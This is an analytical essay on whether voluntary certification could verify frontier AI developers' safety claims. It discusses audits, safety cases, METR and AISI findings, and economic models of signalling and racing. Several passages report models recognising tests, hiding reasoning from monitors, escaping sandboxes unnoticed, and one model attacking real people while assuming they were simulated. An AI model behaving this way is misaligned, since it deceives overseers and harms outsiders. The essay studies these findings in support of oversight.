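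Rare failures are harder still to rule out. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 clean tests, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 tries. A model that handles a million tasks a day could meet that limit and still fail nearly a thousand times a day. For a failure that could kill thousands of people, a limit of one in 1,000 is far too high, and testers can't stage enough realistic catastrophes to do much better. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

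### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can check the same claim thoroughly or superficially, and outsiders need to know which. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. For example, a developer might claim to monitor everything its AI agents do inside the company.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit that relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers the properties of one system. For example, the auditor might test the monitoring software on sample cases but accept the company's word about where it runs. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the highest level of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.

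At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The auditor might interview the staff who receive alerts, check what they did about them and look for agents that the software doesn't cover. The paper proposes AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

AAL-3 would require the auditor to take even less on trust and to examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. The auditor might collect logs directly from the company's computers and compare them with the logs the company provides. Nobody can do this yet at a frontier developer, for technical and organisational reasons.

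At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The auditor would have to check continuously, using methods that work even if managers falsify the logs or hide a computing cluster. This level isn't feasible yet either. It would be most useful between parties with strong reasons to distrust each other, such as rival developers or rival governments.

An honest certifier would publish the level next to the claim. The claim "follows its monitoring policy" deserves much less confidence at AAL-1 than at AAL-2. But the levels mostly concern whether the company is telling the truth, and a truthful company can be wrong about its own models. An AAL-4 audit could prove that a developer ran every alignment test as described, but those tests might still miss a problem.

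### Safety cases

Test results alone aren't enough to support the fourth claim, because someone has to explain why they make a catastrophe unlikely. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write them for their regulators. Unlike a checklist, a safety case lets a reviewer challenge each step of the reasoning, including the assumption that the developer has thought of all the important dangers.

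In 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The LessWrong post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes it as the first time a model developer had made something like a safety case. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar form. It makes eight main claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm, and that Anthropic would probably contain some of the harm from misalignment it doesn't know about.

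The third claim in that section is that severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the details of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Individually, these show only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together.

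Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a reviewer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a model is badly misaligned. The model then passes a check that a misaligned model would pass half the time and a well-behaved model would always pass. The chance of misalignment falls to one in nine. Passing a second, independent check of the same quality lowers it to one in 17. But if a misaligned model would pass both checks for the same reason, such as having noticed that they are tests, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at one in nine. Anthropic lists a similar problem among the limitations of its argument, saying that its models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

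A certifier could state that a developer has written a safety case and that competent reviewers found no fatal gap in it. This claim is useful because reviewers do find gaps. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's argument about an earlier risk, from AI automating research and development, did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report. But a safety case's conclusion can still be false even when reviewers find no gap, especially in a field this young.

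Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that reviewers have enough to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers' public claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, that no company's claims cover all the important questions, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If she is right, a certifier would have to make the fourth claim precise enough to test before certifying it.

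### METR's review of Anthropic

The best recent test of the fourth claim is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). In the August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from "very low" in February. The reviewers examined whether that rating was right for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

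Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal version that were missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

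Turning this agreement into a certificate for Anthropic's safety work would be a mistake. If a model is safe because it is weak, its developer could do poor safety work and still get the same low risk rating, so an accurate rating of the model would mislead people about the developer. The rating would also become less reliable as models became more capable, which is when a certificate would matter most.

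The doubt about detection is even more damaging. If a method would pass a model whether or not it was dangerous, a pass is no evidence of safety, however sincerely the reviewers believe the model is safe. Jurkovic and colleagues had other reasons for their best guess, so their review is much better evidence than that. But certifying the fourth claim would require some idea of how often the method passes a dangerous model, and nobody has that.

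More access only partly solves the problem. METR had extensive non-public data for a separate assessment in November, and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, this time looking at the risk from AI automating research. But according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A certifier with the same documents would still have had to choose between pass and fail.

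### Models that recognise tests

Testers also have to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is a problem for a certifier because a badly aligned model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. This could happen without the developer cheating or even knowing about it.

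A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harmless if it would behave the same way without it. Anthropic has tried to find out whether the suspicion matters with tools that read a model's internal activity. A second AI then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped a choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint seems fair, because the 43% could include both cases where the model became a little more polite and cases where it stopped attacking people, which would be much more worrying.

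Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. A certifier should adopt that rule, because otherwise a developer could explain away almost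 any failed test.

If tests before release are unreliable, the natural fallback is to monitor models afterwards. Developers commonly use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

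One of those properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only those that would take about six, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

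AISI also instructed models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 notes that Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about one run in six. AISI had also turned off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

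Monitoring still works, but how reliably depends on the model and the setting. A certifier could truthfully publish how often a named monitor caught a named model escaping a named sandbox. It couldn't assume the same rate for the next model. In AISI's weakest sandbox, a figure from before Mythos 5.2 would have understated that model's rate of unnoticed escapes by a factor of three or more.

### How long the claims stay true

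An ISO 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. This is reasonable for a management system, because a company's committees and reporting lines change fairly slowly, but its models change much faster. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July, METR published its misalignment review on 20 October, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A certificate based on that review and issued the same day would already have been three months out of date, and less than three weeks later Anthropic would have been selling a model the review did not cover.

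METR dealt with this in an earlier pilot by naming the dates its findings covered. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Naming the dates is honest, but a finding about March is of limited help to a customer choosing a model in December.

Alternatively, a certificate could stay valid for as long as certain conditions hold, instead of until a fixed date. Anthropic tried a version of this in its 2025 report, arguing that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also hold for future models within a specified scope (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to lapse automatically once its main assumptions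 fail. They propose occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, a new review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

This plan is sensible and would probably work for the first two claims. A certificate for a company's processes could last a year if the company had to report major changes. A safeguard's test result would hold until the developer changed the safeguard or the model behind it, or until somebody published a new attack. The fourth claim would often need a condition like "no model much more capable than this one". Because new models come out every few months, the certifier would have to start again almost as soon as it finished.

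### Starting with what auditors can check

A supporter of certification can accept all this and still want to start certifying now. Auditors can already check claims about process, and demand for certificates would create a market for better measurement.

The first half of that reply is right. An auditor with good access and today's methods could have found that the filters were off for contractors' chats, or that a search for incidents had skipped a set of transcripts. These were serious mistakes, and it would be silly not to check for them just because alignment is still unsolved.

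The second half, that demand for certificates would pay for better measurement, is more doubtful. A developer needs a pass from its certifier, and a more searching test makes a pass less likely. Demand would pay for better measurement only if customers, insurers or governments insisted on more than the easiest certificate available. Besides relying on demand, Brundage and colleagues ask philanthropists, governments and developers to fund the research that would make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible, and they ask leading developers to take part in early trials.

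Cotra thinks that the field needs new evidence about loss of control more than it needs verification of what companies already claim. She wants outside investigators to test hypotheses about the risk and publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the models and the investigators. A certifier's standard could help by requiring each developer, for example, to measure how its model's behaviour changes when the model treats a situation as a test, and to publish the result even if it is unflattering. An auditor could already check that the developer had run the experiment and published the result. The certificate would still cover only a process, but the results would give later certifiers some of the data they need to judge the models themselves.

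## The argument that certification raises standards

A certifier that sticks to what auditors can check today might still make developers more careful. The argument that it would goes roughly like this:

1. Outsiders can't see how good a developer's safety work is.
2. A certificate shows them.
3. Somebody rewards developers that have one.
4. The reward is worth more than it costs to meet the standard.
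5. So developers improve their safety work.

It's hard to dispute that outsiders can't see most safety and alignment work, or that an honest certificate would show them some of it. The claim that certification would reward developers for better work is much weaker. Someone has to provide the reward, it has to be large enough to change what developers do, and it has to go to developers that improve as well as those that were already careful.

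### Lemons and signals

The economics behind the argument starts with a model of the used-car market in Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*. In the model, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones (the lemons), so all cars must have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, and the rest are worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. The same thing happens at any price *p*, because the cars on offer are worth only 3*p*/4 on average to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

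The AI market won't collapse like this, since customers can see much of what they are buying, such as how well a model writes code. But they can't see most of the safety work. A developer that gets no credit for that work won't leave the market the way owners of good cars do, but it will probably do less of the work. Akerlof also notes that when buyers judge sellers by an average, most of the return on good quality goes to the whole group. Similarly, a careful developer that makes the public trust AI a bit more shares the benefit with its careless rivals.

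Akerlof lists several remedies, including guarantees, brand names, licences and diplomas. A brand name works because disappointed customers can punish the seller by buying less next time. That is a poor defence against a rare catastrophe, because customers learn about the quality only after the catastrophe, whereas they could learn about it beforehand from a certificate.

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) deals with a similar problem in hiring. An employer can't tell productive workers from unproductive ones, but can see how much education they have. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) explains, Spence assumed that education takes less effort, money or time for productive workers. If employers pay educated workers more, productive workers may find education worthwhile while unproductive ones don't. Employers are then right to believe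 that educated workers are more productive. This works only if the difference in effort, money or time between the two groups is large enough.

Spence also found a second stable outcome, in which employers assume education is no sign of ability and pay everybody the same, so nobody has a reason to get educated. AI certification could get stuck like this too. Customers wouldn't ask for certificates because few developers had them, and developers wouldn't apply because customers didn't ask. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a certifier may have to advertise the value of its certificate so that customers know to penalise developers that fail.

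To isolate the effect of the signal, Spence assumed that education does not make workers more productive. In his model, employers can still use it to tell exactly which workers are more productive. This is more awkward for supporters of certification, because it means a certificate could perfectly identify the safer developers without making any developer safer.

### Sorting developers and changing them

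Suppose buyers pay a certified developer $60 million a year more than an uncertified one (all figures here are made up). Meeting the standard costs a careful firm $40 million a year, because it already does the safety work and only needs to keep better records and pay for an audit. It would cost a careless firm $100 million, because that firm would have to build a proper safety team. The careful firm gains $20 million a year from certification, but the careless firm would lose $40 million, so it doesn't apply.

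The certificate lets buyers tell the careful firm from the other one. That does some good, because customers may move to the careful firm, and the extra income may help it survive. But neither firm is any safer than before, so certification hasn't raised standards.

A third firm might fall short of the standard but be able to improve enough to meet it for 50. It would gain 10 by doing so, and it is the only one of the three whose safety work would get better. The benefit of certification therefore depends heavily on how many developers are like the third firm. There may not be many, since Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that an industry body for frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen members.

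The certifier could lower the standard until meeting it cost the careless firm only 55, and that firm would then improve a little. But the careful firm could cut its safety work back to the new standard and keep its certificate. Graded certificates would help. The green-building certificate LEED has several levels, as Worley notes, so a builder can earn a higher one by going beyond the minimum. The AI Assurance Levels wouldn't help in this way, because they grade how thorough the audit is, not how safe the developer is.

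All this assumes that firms can't cheat. Suppose a firm can fake compliance at a cost of 20, for instance by preparing records for the auditor that don't match what its staff do.

| Firm | Cost of meeting the standard | Gain from an honest certificate, reward 60 | Gain from a fake, reward 60 | Gain from an honest certificate, reward 30 | Gain from a fake, reward 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 20 | 40 | −10 | 10 |
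| Able to improve | 50 | 10 | 40 | −20 | 10 |
| Careless | 100 | −40 | 40 | −70 | 10 |

If the auditor never catches anyone, every firm does best by faking. Even the careful firm saves 20 by showing the auditor a staged version of its work instead of its real systems. Once buyers realise that anybody can get the certificate for 20, they will stop paying 60 for it.

The auditor can prevent this without catching every fake. If it catches a fraction *q* of them and refuses those firms a certificate, a faker expects to gain 60(1 − *q*) − 20. The careful firm prefers honesty once *q* exceeds a third, and the firm that can improve prefers it once *q* exceeds a half. The careless firm gives up faking only once *q* exceeds two-thirds. If public exposure also costs a faker who is caught 40 in lost business, the careless firm's threshold drops to two-fifths. This is why Cihon and colleagues want failing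 an assessment to be expensive.

They also warn against making the assessment too burdensome, because developers that meet the standard may decline to take part. In the example, an audit that added more than 20 to the careful firm's costs would drive it away. A voluntary certifier therefore can't keep adding checks and penalties until nobody dares to cheat. An honest developer may also stay away if it fears that the auditor will fail it by mistake.

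If the reward falls to 30, meeting the standard honestly loses money for all three firms. Nobody applies if the auditors are good, but if they are bad, only firms that fake compliance apply, and the certificate becomes a sign that a firm is dishonest. Certification was supposed to solve this problem of adverse selection, which Akerlof described in the market for used cars.

### Who would reward a certified developer

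Miles Brundage, who led the work on AI Assurance Levels, has founded a think tank, AVERI, to promote independent audits. In an interview for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), he named several groups that might demand such audits.

Large businesses that buy AI models are the most obvious group to want certification. Brundage expects them to want assurance that a model will work as promised and doesn't pose hidden risks. This seems plausible, because a company that lets an AI agent into its files has good reason to worry that the agent will delete or leak them. But the same company has little reason to pay for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and may even dislike the filter if it also blocks some harmless requests.

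Insurers might also reward certification by charging certified developers less, and they could require audits before they insure businesses that depend on AI. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI has had many conversations with insurers, and that one specialist, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to it. But an insurer can cut premiums only by as much as it expects to save. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $500 million and thinks certification cuts the yearly chance of a full payout from 2% to 1%. It would save an average of $5 million a year, which is a small sum for a frontier developer.

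Higher limits would allow bigger discounts, but insurers struggle to cover catastrophes. Thomas points out that the pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and the government provides further cover beyond that. He also doubts that insurers know enough to reward the best practice. Cybersecurity insurers eventually made their customers safer, but mostly by getting them to adopt old precautions, such as installing software updates promptly. An AI insurer could probably do some good by discouraging gross negligence in the same way.

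Investors might also push developers to be audited. Brundage argues that a publicly traded developer that skipped audits could face shareholder lawsuits or SEC action if something went wrong and its share price collapsed. Anthropic has since filed to go public, so its lawyers presumably take this risk seriously. But investors would be paying for audits to avoid a fall in the share price, and that loss could be far smaller than the harm to everyone else.

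Unlike most customers, governments have a reason to care about people who will never use the product. A single procurement rule requiring certification could also end a situation in which customers don't ask for it and developers don't apply. But officials would have to follow the rule even when the best model wasn't certified.

Some AI researchers also care about how careful their employer is. Thomas mentions a recent series of prominent resignations from frontier developers over safety, and Kahn reports that current and former staff of these companies have donated to AVERI. If a developer employed 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, and certification made them willing to work for 2% less, the developer would save $20 million a year. That is an optimistic guess, because people who already work at a company know more about it than they could learn from a certificate, so certification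 would mainly sway new recruits. The resignations could also show how little staff can do. Thomas takes them to suggest that competitive pressure keeps overriding safety concerns.

Finally, courts might reward certification. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says Connecticut's pilot would let certification help a company in court without shielding it completely. How much a developer would pay for this help depends on how much it expects to lose without it, which could be a lot in ordinary lawsuits. But Thomas argues that developers will discount the threat of lawsuits over a catastrophe because they couldn't pay the damages anyway.

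### Harm to people who aren't customers

Brundage compares an AI audit to the independent tests that stop a vacuum cleaner's battery from catching fire. People who buy a vacuum cleaner have a strong reason to pay for a safe battery, because a fire would burn down their own house. If an AI model helps somebody start a pandemic, nearly all the victims will be people who had no part in buying it.

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 1,000. On average it prevents $10 billion of harm, so it is well worth the cost to the world. But if the developer's customers would bear only 5% of the harm, the measure is worth just $500 million to them all. They probably wouldn't pay even that, because each customer gets the same protection whether or not it pays extra. If the developer is worth $1 trillion and would lose all of it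 in court after the catastrophe, the measure also saves the developer $1 billion on average. Even if customers paid the full $500 million, the developer would gain only $1.5 billion, so it would be better off not spending the $2 billion.

A supporter of certification can reply that many safety measures protect both customers and outsiders. A model that ignores instructions is a bad product as well as a danger to the public. An agent that breaks into other companies' computers could get its user into serious legal trouble. Money from customers might pay for a lot of useful work on preventing failures like these.

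I think this reply is right about everyday failures. It doesn't help much with holding back a dangerous model, because customers gain nothing from the delay. A certifier that depends on customer demand would also be tempted to fill its standard with things customers like and leave out the rest. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) make a related point in *Both eyes open* about voluntary safety agreements between AI companies. These agreements don't account for harm to outsiders, and government targets can, so the agreements can't replace the targets.

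### The race game

Any reward for safety also has to compete with the reward for getting there first. Worley illustrates this with a game between two companies. Each spends $1 trillion to develop AGI, and the market for it is worth $4 trillion. If one company wins the race, it takes the whole market and makes $3 trillion, while the other loses its $1 trillion. If they tie, they split the market and make $1 trillion each. The companies could agree to go slowly and tie, but each could also pretend to cooperate and race in secret. These are the profits in trillions of dollars:

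| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A makes 1, B makes 1 | A loses 1, B makes 3 |
| **A races** | A makes 3, B loses 1 | A makes 1, B makes 1 |

If B cooperates, A makes $3 trillion by racing and $1 trillion by cooperating. If B races, A makes $1 trillion by racing and loses $1 trillion by cooperating. Racing is therefore $2 trillion better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race.

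The $2 trillion is half the value of the market because racing turns a tie into a win or a loss into a tie, and either change is worth half the market. The cost of development doesn't affect this figure because the company pays it in every case. So the more valuable AGI becomes, the bigger the reward or penalty a certifier would need to keep companies from racing.

An even bigger problem for self-regulation is that each company in the game makes $1 trillion whether they both race or both cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if something forced them to cooperate, so they have a reason to pay for it. Here they would gain nothing, so two companies that cared only about these profits wouldn't pay for an inspector, however much the rest of the world wanted one.

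Worley knows that the profits leave out the danger to everyone else, so he adds a version with an infinite loss if either company races and an infinite gain if both cooperate. That version reflects how much is at stake for humanity, but it doesn't predict what the companies will do, because they would bear only part of the loss.

A more useful question is how much the companies themselves stand to lose. Suppose that if either races, each expects to lose *D* trillion dollars, perhaps because a disaster would turn governments against the whole industry. Two racing companies now make 1 − *D* each instead of 1, so each would pay up to *D* for enforcement that worked. If *D* is more than 2, A also prefers to cooperate as long as B does, because racing would bring it only 3 − *D*, but it would still race if it thought B was racing. A certifier could then do a great deal of good just by proving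 to each company that the other was keeping its word.

Developers therefore have a selfish reason to set up a strict certifier if they think a disaster would ruin them too. Bova and colleagues similarly found, in a more elaborate model, that oversight deterred unsafe behaviour more easily once companies recognised that a disaster would hurt all of them.

Worley suggests several ways for an industry body to discourage racing: inspections, financial penalties written into contracts, public shaming, sharing discoveries among members, and shutting down any AGI built outside the agreement. Together they must cost a racer more than $2 trillion. If inspectors caught only half of all secret races, a fine would have to exceed $4 trillion, more than the winner's entire profit. Shutting down the racer's AGI is more practical because it takes away the prize. A company whose rival cooperates would then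 do better to cooperate too, if it expects inspectors to catch it more than half the time. But a voluntary certifier can't shut down anything, and Worley concedes that a government may have to enforce some of his penalties.

The real market is probably less extreme than Worley's game. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell frontier models, so the first company to reach a new capability doesn't take every customer. They also compete again with each new model, so they can punish a rival that broke an agreement. Both facts make cooperation easier, but the basic problem remains because a company keeps the gains from going faster while most of the danger falls on others.

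### Anthropic's dropped guarantee

In early 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee about releasing new models. Thomas, who calls the guarantee "industry-leading", quotes the company as saying that it didn't make sense to keep "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". He adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on safety tests before release.

This is roughly what Worley's game predicts for a company that cooperates while its rival races. It is also evidence against the idea that companies will gain enough from a good reputation to justify the cost of safety. Anthropic had made a prominent promise, and whatever it gained from that promise in sales, recruitment or goodwill apparently wasn't enough to justify keeping it.

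A supporter of certification could say that the promise earned too little because nobody outside the company could verify it, and that a certificate would have helped. Another explanation is that customers believed the promise but weren't willing to pay much for it. Anthropic's stated reason fits the second explanation better, since it was about competitors getting ahead, not customers doubting its word. But companies don't always give their real reasons, and one case isn't enough to decide between the explanations.

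Anthropic could have kept the guarantee and accepted slower growth, so Thomas goes too far in saying that the structure of competition left it "no choice". It also went on doing other voluntary safety work, such as publishing risk reports and letting METR criticise them. Competition seems to first weaken the promises that would lose a company the most business. A promise not to release a model is among these, while a report costs little to publish and may even be good publicity.

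A certifier might turn a unilateral guarantee into a collective one. If Anthropic's rivals had all held certificates that required the same guarantee, none of them would have fallen behind by keeping it. The certificate would mainly let several firms commit together, rather than reward one careful firm. This works only if the important rivals join and can't easily leave, which is why Thomas wants membership to be compulsory.

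### Self-regulators and the threat of government

Even if the important rivals do join, they may build a lenient certifier. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an industry body that polices fraud among its own members, as stock exchanges do. The body decides how often to investigate members and how severely to punish them, and the members then compete for customers. Because the body acts in its members' interests, it investigates less often than customers would like. Roughly speaking, when investigations are rare, customers have to leave members a bigger profit to give them a reason to be honest. Control over enforcement therefore gives members market power, even if they otherwise compete fiercely.

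The threat of government enforcement makes the body stricter, but only enough to keep the government from stepping in. Suppose customers would like the body to investigate 60% of members each year, and the body would prefer 20%. If the government steps in whenever the figure falls below 40%, the body will investigate 40%. Van Koten and Ortmann's *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2016) tested the theory in an experiment and found that its predictions held. According to the theory, the threat can work even when the government is worse at oversight than the industry body, which is encouraging for AI given the doubts about CAISI's resources.

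Because the planned Standards Authority would have no supervisor, its strictness should, under the model, depend on how much the companies fear Congress or the White House. The three bills before Congress create some of that fear, but Trump's opposition to federal legislation removes much of it. The authority should become more lenient if the bills fail and new ones become unlikely, and suddenly stricter if a serious accident makes legislation likely.

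Still, a body strict enough to satisfy the government might not be strict enough for the public. Officials may step in only when they see a scandal, and an AI company's most dangerous mistakes may stay hidden until it is too late. Also, DeMarzo and colleagues were modelling fraud against customers, who have a reason to notice when someone cheats them, whereas the people most at risk from an AI catastrophe may have no dealings with the developer.

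A self-regulator can even leave customers worse off than having none. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) presents a later model in which customers can punish bad performance by withdrawing their trust. Investigations by an industry body can crowd out that punishment, which benefits the members and hurts the customers. Similarly, customers of a certified AI developer might forgive a bad incident more readily than they should.

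### Paying auditors to find problems

Certification also needs auditors who want to find faults. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, published 2024) modelled how a government might pay for such auditors during an AI race. Companies can develop AI safely or skip the precautions. In the main case, an unsafe company works one and a half times as fast as a safe one and runs a 60% risk of disaster. Auditors can invest in good methods, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or save their money and catch nobody. A company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

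The government can't tell good auditors from bad ones, but the companies can, and many of them are safe only when they face a good auditor. As a result, the most obvious way of paying auditors, a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, doesn't work.

In the paper's units, good methods cost an auditor 1 and the bounty for catching an unsafe company is 1.2. If a good auditor deters companies from behaving unsafely, it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 1. An auditor that doesn't invest in good methods loses nothing, so it does better. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. A bigger bounty doesn't solve this, because a good auditor still earns no bounty when companies behave safely.

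Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor 1.2 in advance and taking the money back if the government discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. They call this "vigilant incentives". A good auditor now keeps its payment when companies behave well, and comes out 0.2 ahead. A bad auditor loses its payment when companies take advantage of it and ends up with nothing, so investing in good auditing is now the better choice. In simulations where companies and auditors gradually copied whoever was doing best, most of the improvement came in cases where society wanted companies to be safe but competition pushed them to be unsafe. Some auditors still grew complacent once companies were behaving well.

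This supports part of the case for certification. Good auditors can change how companies behave even if they rarely catch anyone, because companies expect misconduct to be caught. It also suggests judging a certifier by the problems it missed rather than by how many developers it failed. The plan to revoke an IVO's licence when its work fails in practice roughly applies this idea.

But the government has to find out what the auditors missed, which takes its own expertise and constant monitoring. For minor incidents, it can do this afterward and take the money back, but after a catastrophe that would be far too late. The benefits also shrank when the number of AI companies fell from the 50 in the main simulations to ten, which is closer to the size of the frontier industry.

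Government inspectors might do better in some respects. In the 2023 version, a government inspector that caught unsafe companies as often as the good auditors did prevented all the unsafe behaviour that society wanted to stop. But it also slowed companies down when the risk was worth taking, which private auditors did much less. The 2023 version therefore favours private auditors when nobody knows how large the risk is. Unnecessary delays mattered much less, however, if AI could do great harm to outsiders, so this advantage of private auditors should matter less to someone who thinks frontier AI could kill millions of people.

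Most importantly, the audits in the model are compulsory. A company can choose its auditor, but it can't release an advanced system without an audit. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that wanted to be unsafe could also avoid a good auditor by going without the certificate.

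## What voluntary certification did in other industries

Other industries have run voluntary certification schemes for decades, and economists have studied some of them closely. They use "selection" for which firms join a scheme and "treatment" for what joining changes. A certificate can identify the better firms without improving any of them. A scheme that attracts careless firms does badly on selection, but it can still be useful if it makes those firms more careful.

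### TRUSTe

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed on their sign-up and checkout pages. Worley counted it as a success, largely because it had helped to keep governments outside the EU from regulating online businesses much. That was a success for the websites, but it doesn't show whether a site with the seal was safe to use.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman 2009) tested this on about half a million of the web's most popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. It entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered, using a virtual computer, and checked for spyware.

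Of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites in the sample, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. Edelman shows that a seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Here, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites held it, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal should have made a visitor trust a site less. One seal holder made advertising software that reinstalled itself after users removed it, sometimes disguised as a printer driver.

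Big commercial sites might be more likely both to want a seal and to be flagged by an automated test, so Edelman accounted for traffic and separately looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. TRUSTe's members still did worse. A more serious problem is that SiteAdvisor's tests didn't measure compliance with TRUSTe's rules. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal, because TRUSTe had no rule against it. So some of these sites may have met a standard that left out what visitors cared about, which is means-ends decoupling. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

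TRUSTe's membership seems to have got worse over time. Its founders were trustworthy companies that preferred a private seal to government regulation, and Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among its 28 members in January 1998. The untrustworthy share rose to 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4% apparently because it includes members outside the main sample.) He judged every site by its later behaviour, so he had to assume that the bad ones had always been bad. He explains the decline by saying that the early members gave the seal a good reputation, and worse sites could then profit from it because visitors were slow to learn that the membership had changed. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also start with well-known companies, and its approval might be worth most to a later applicant with a weaker record.

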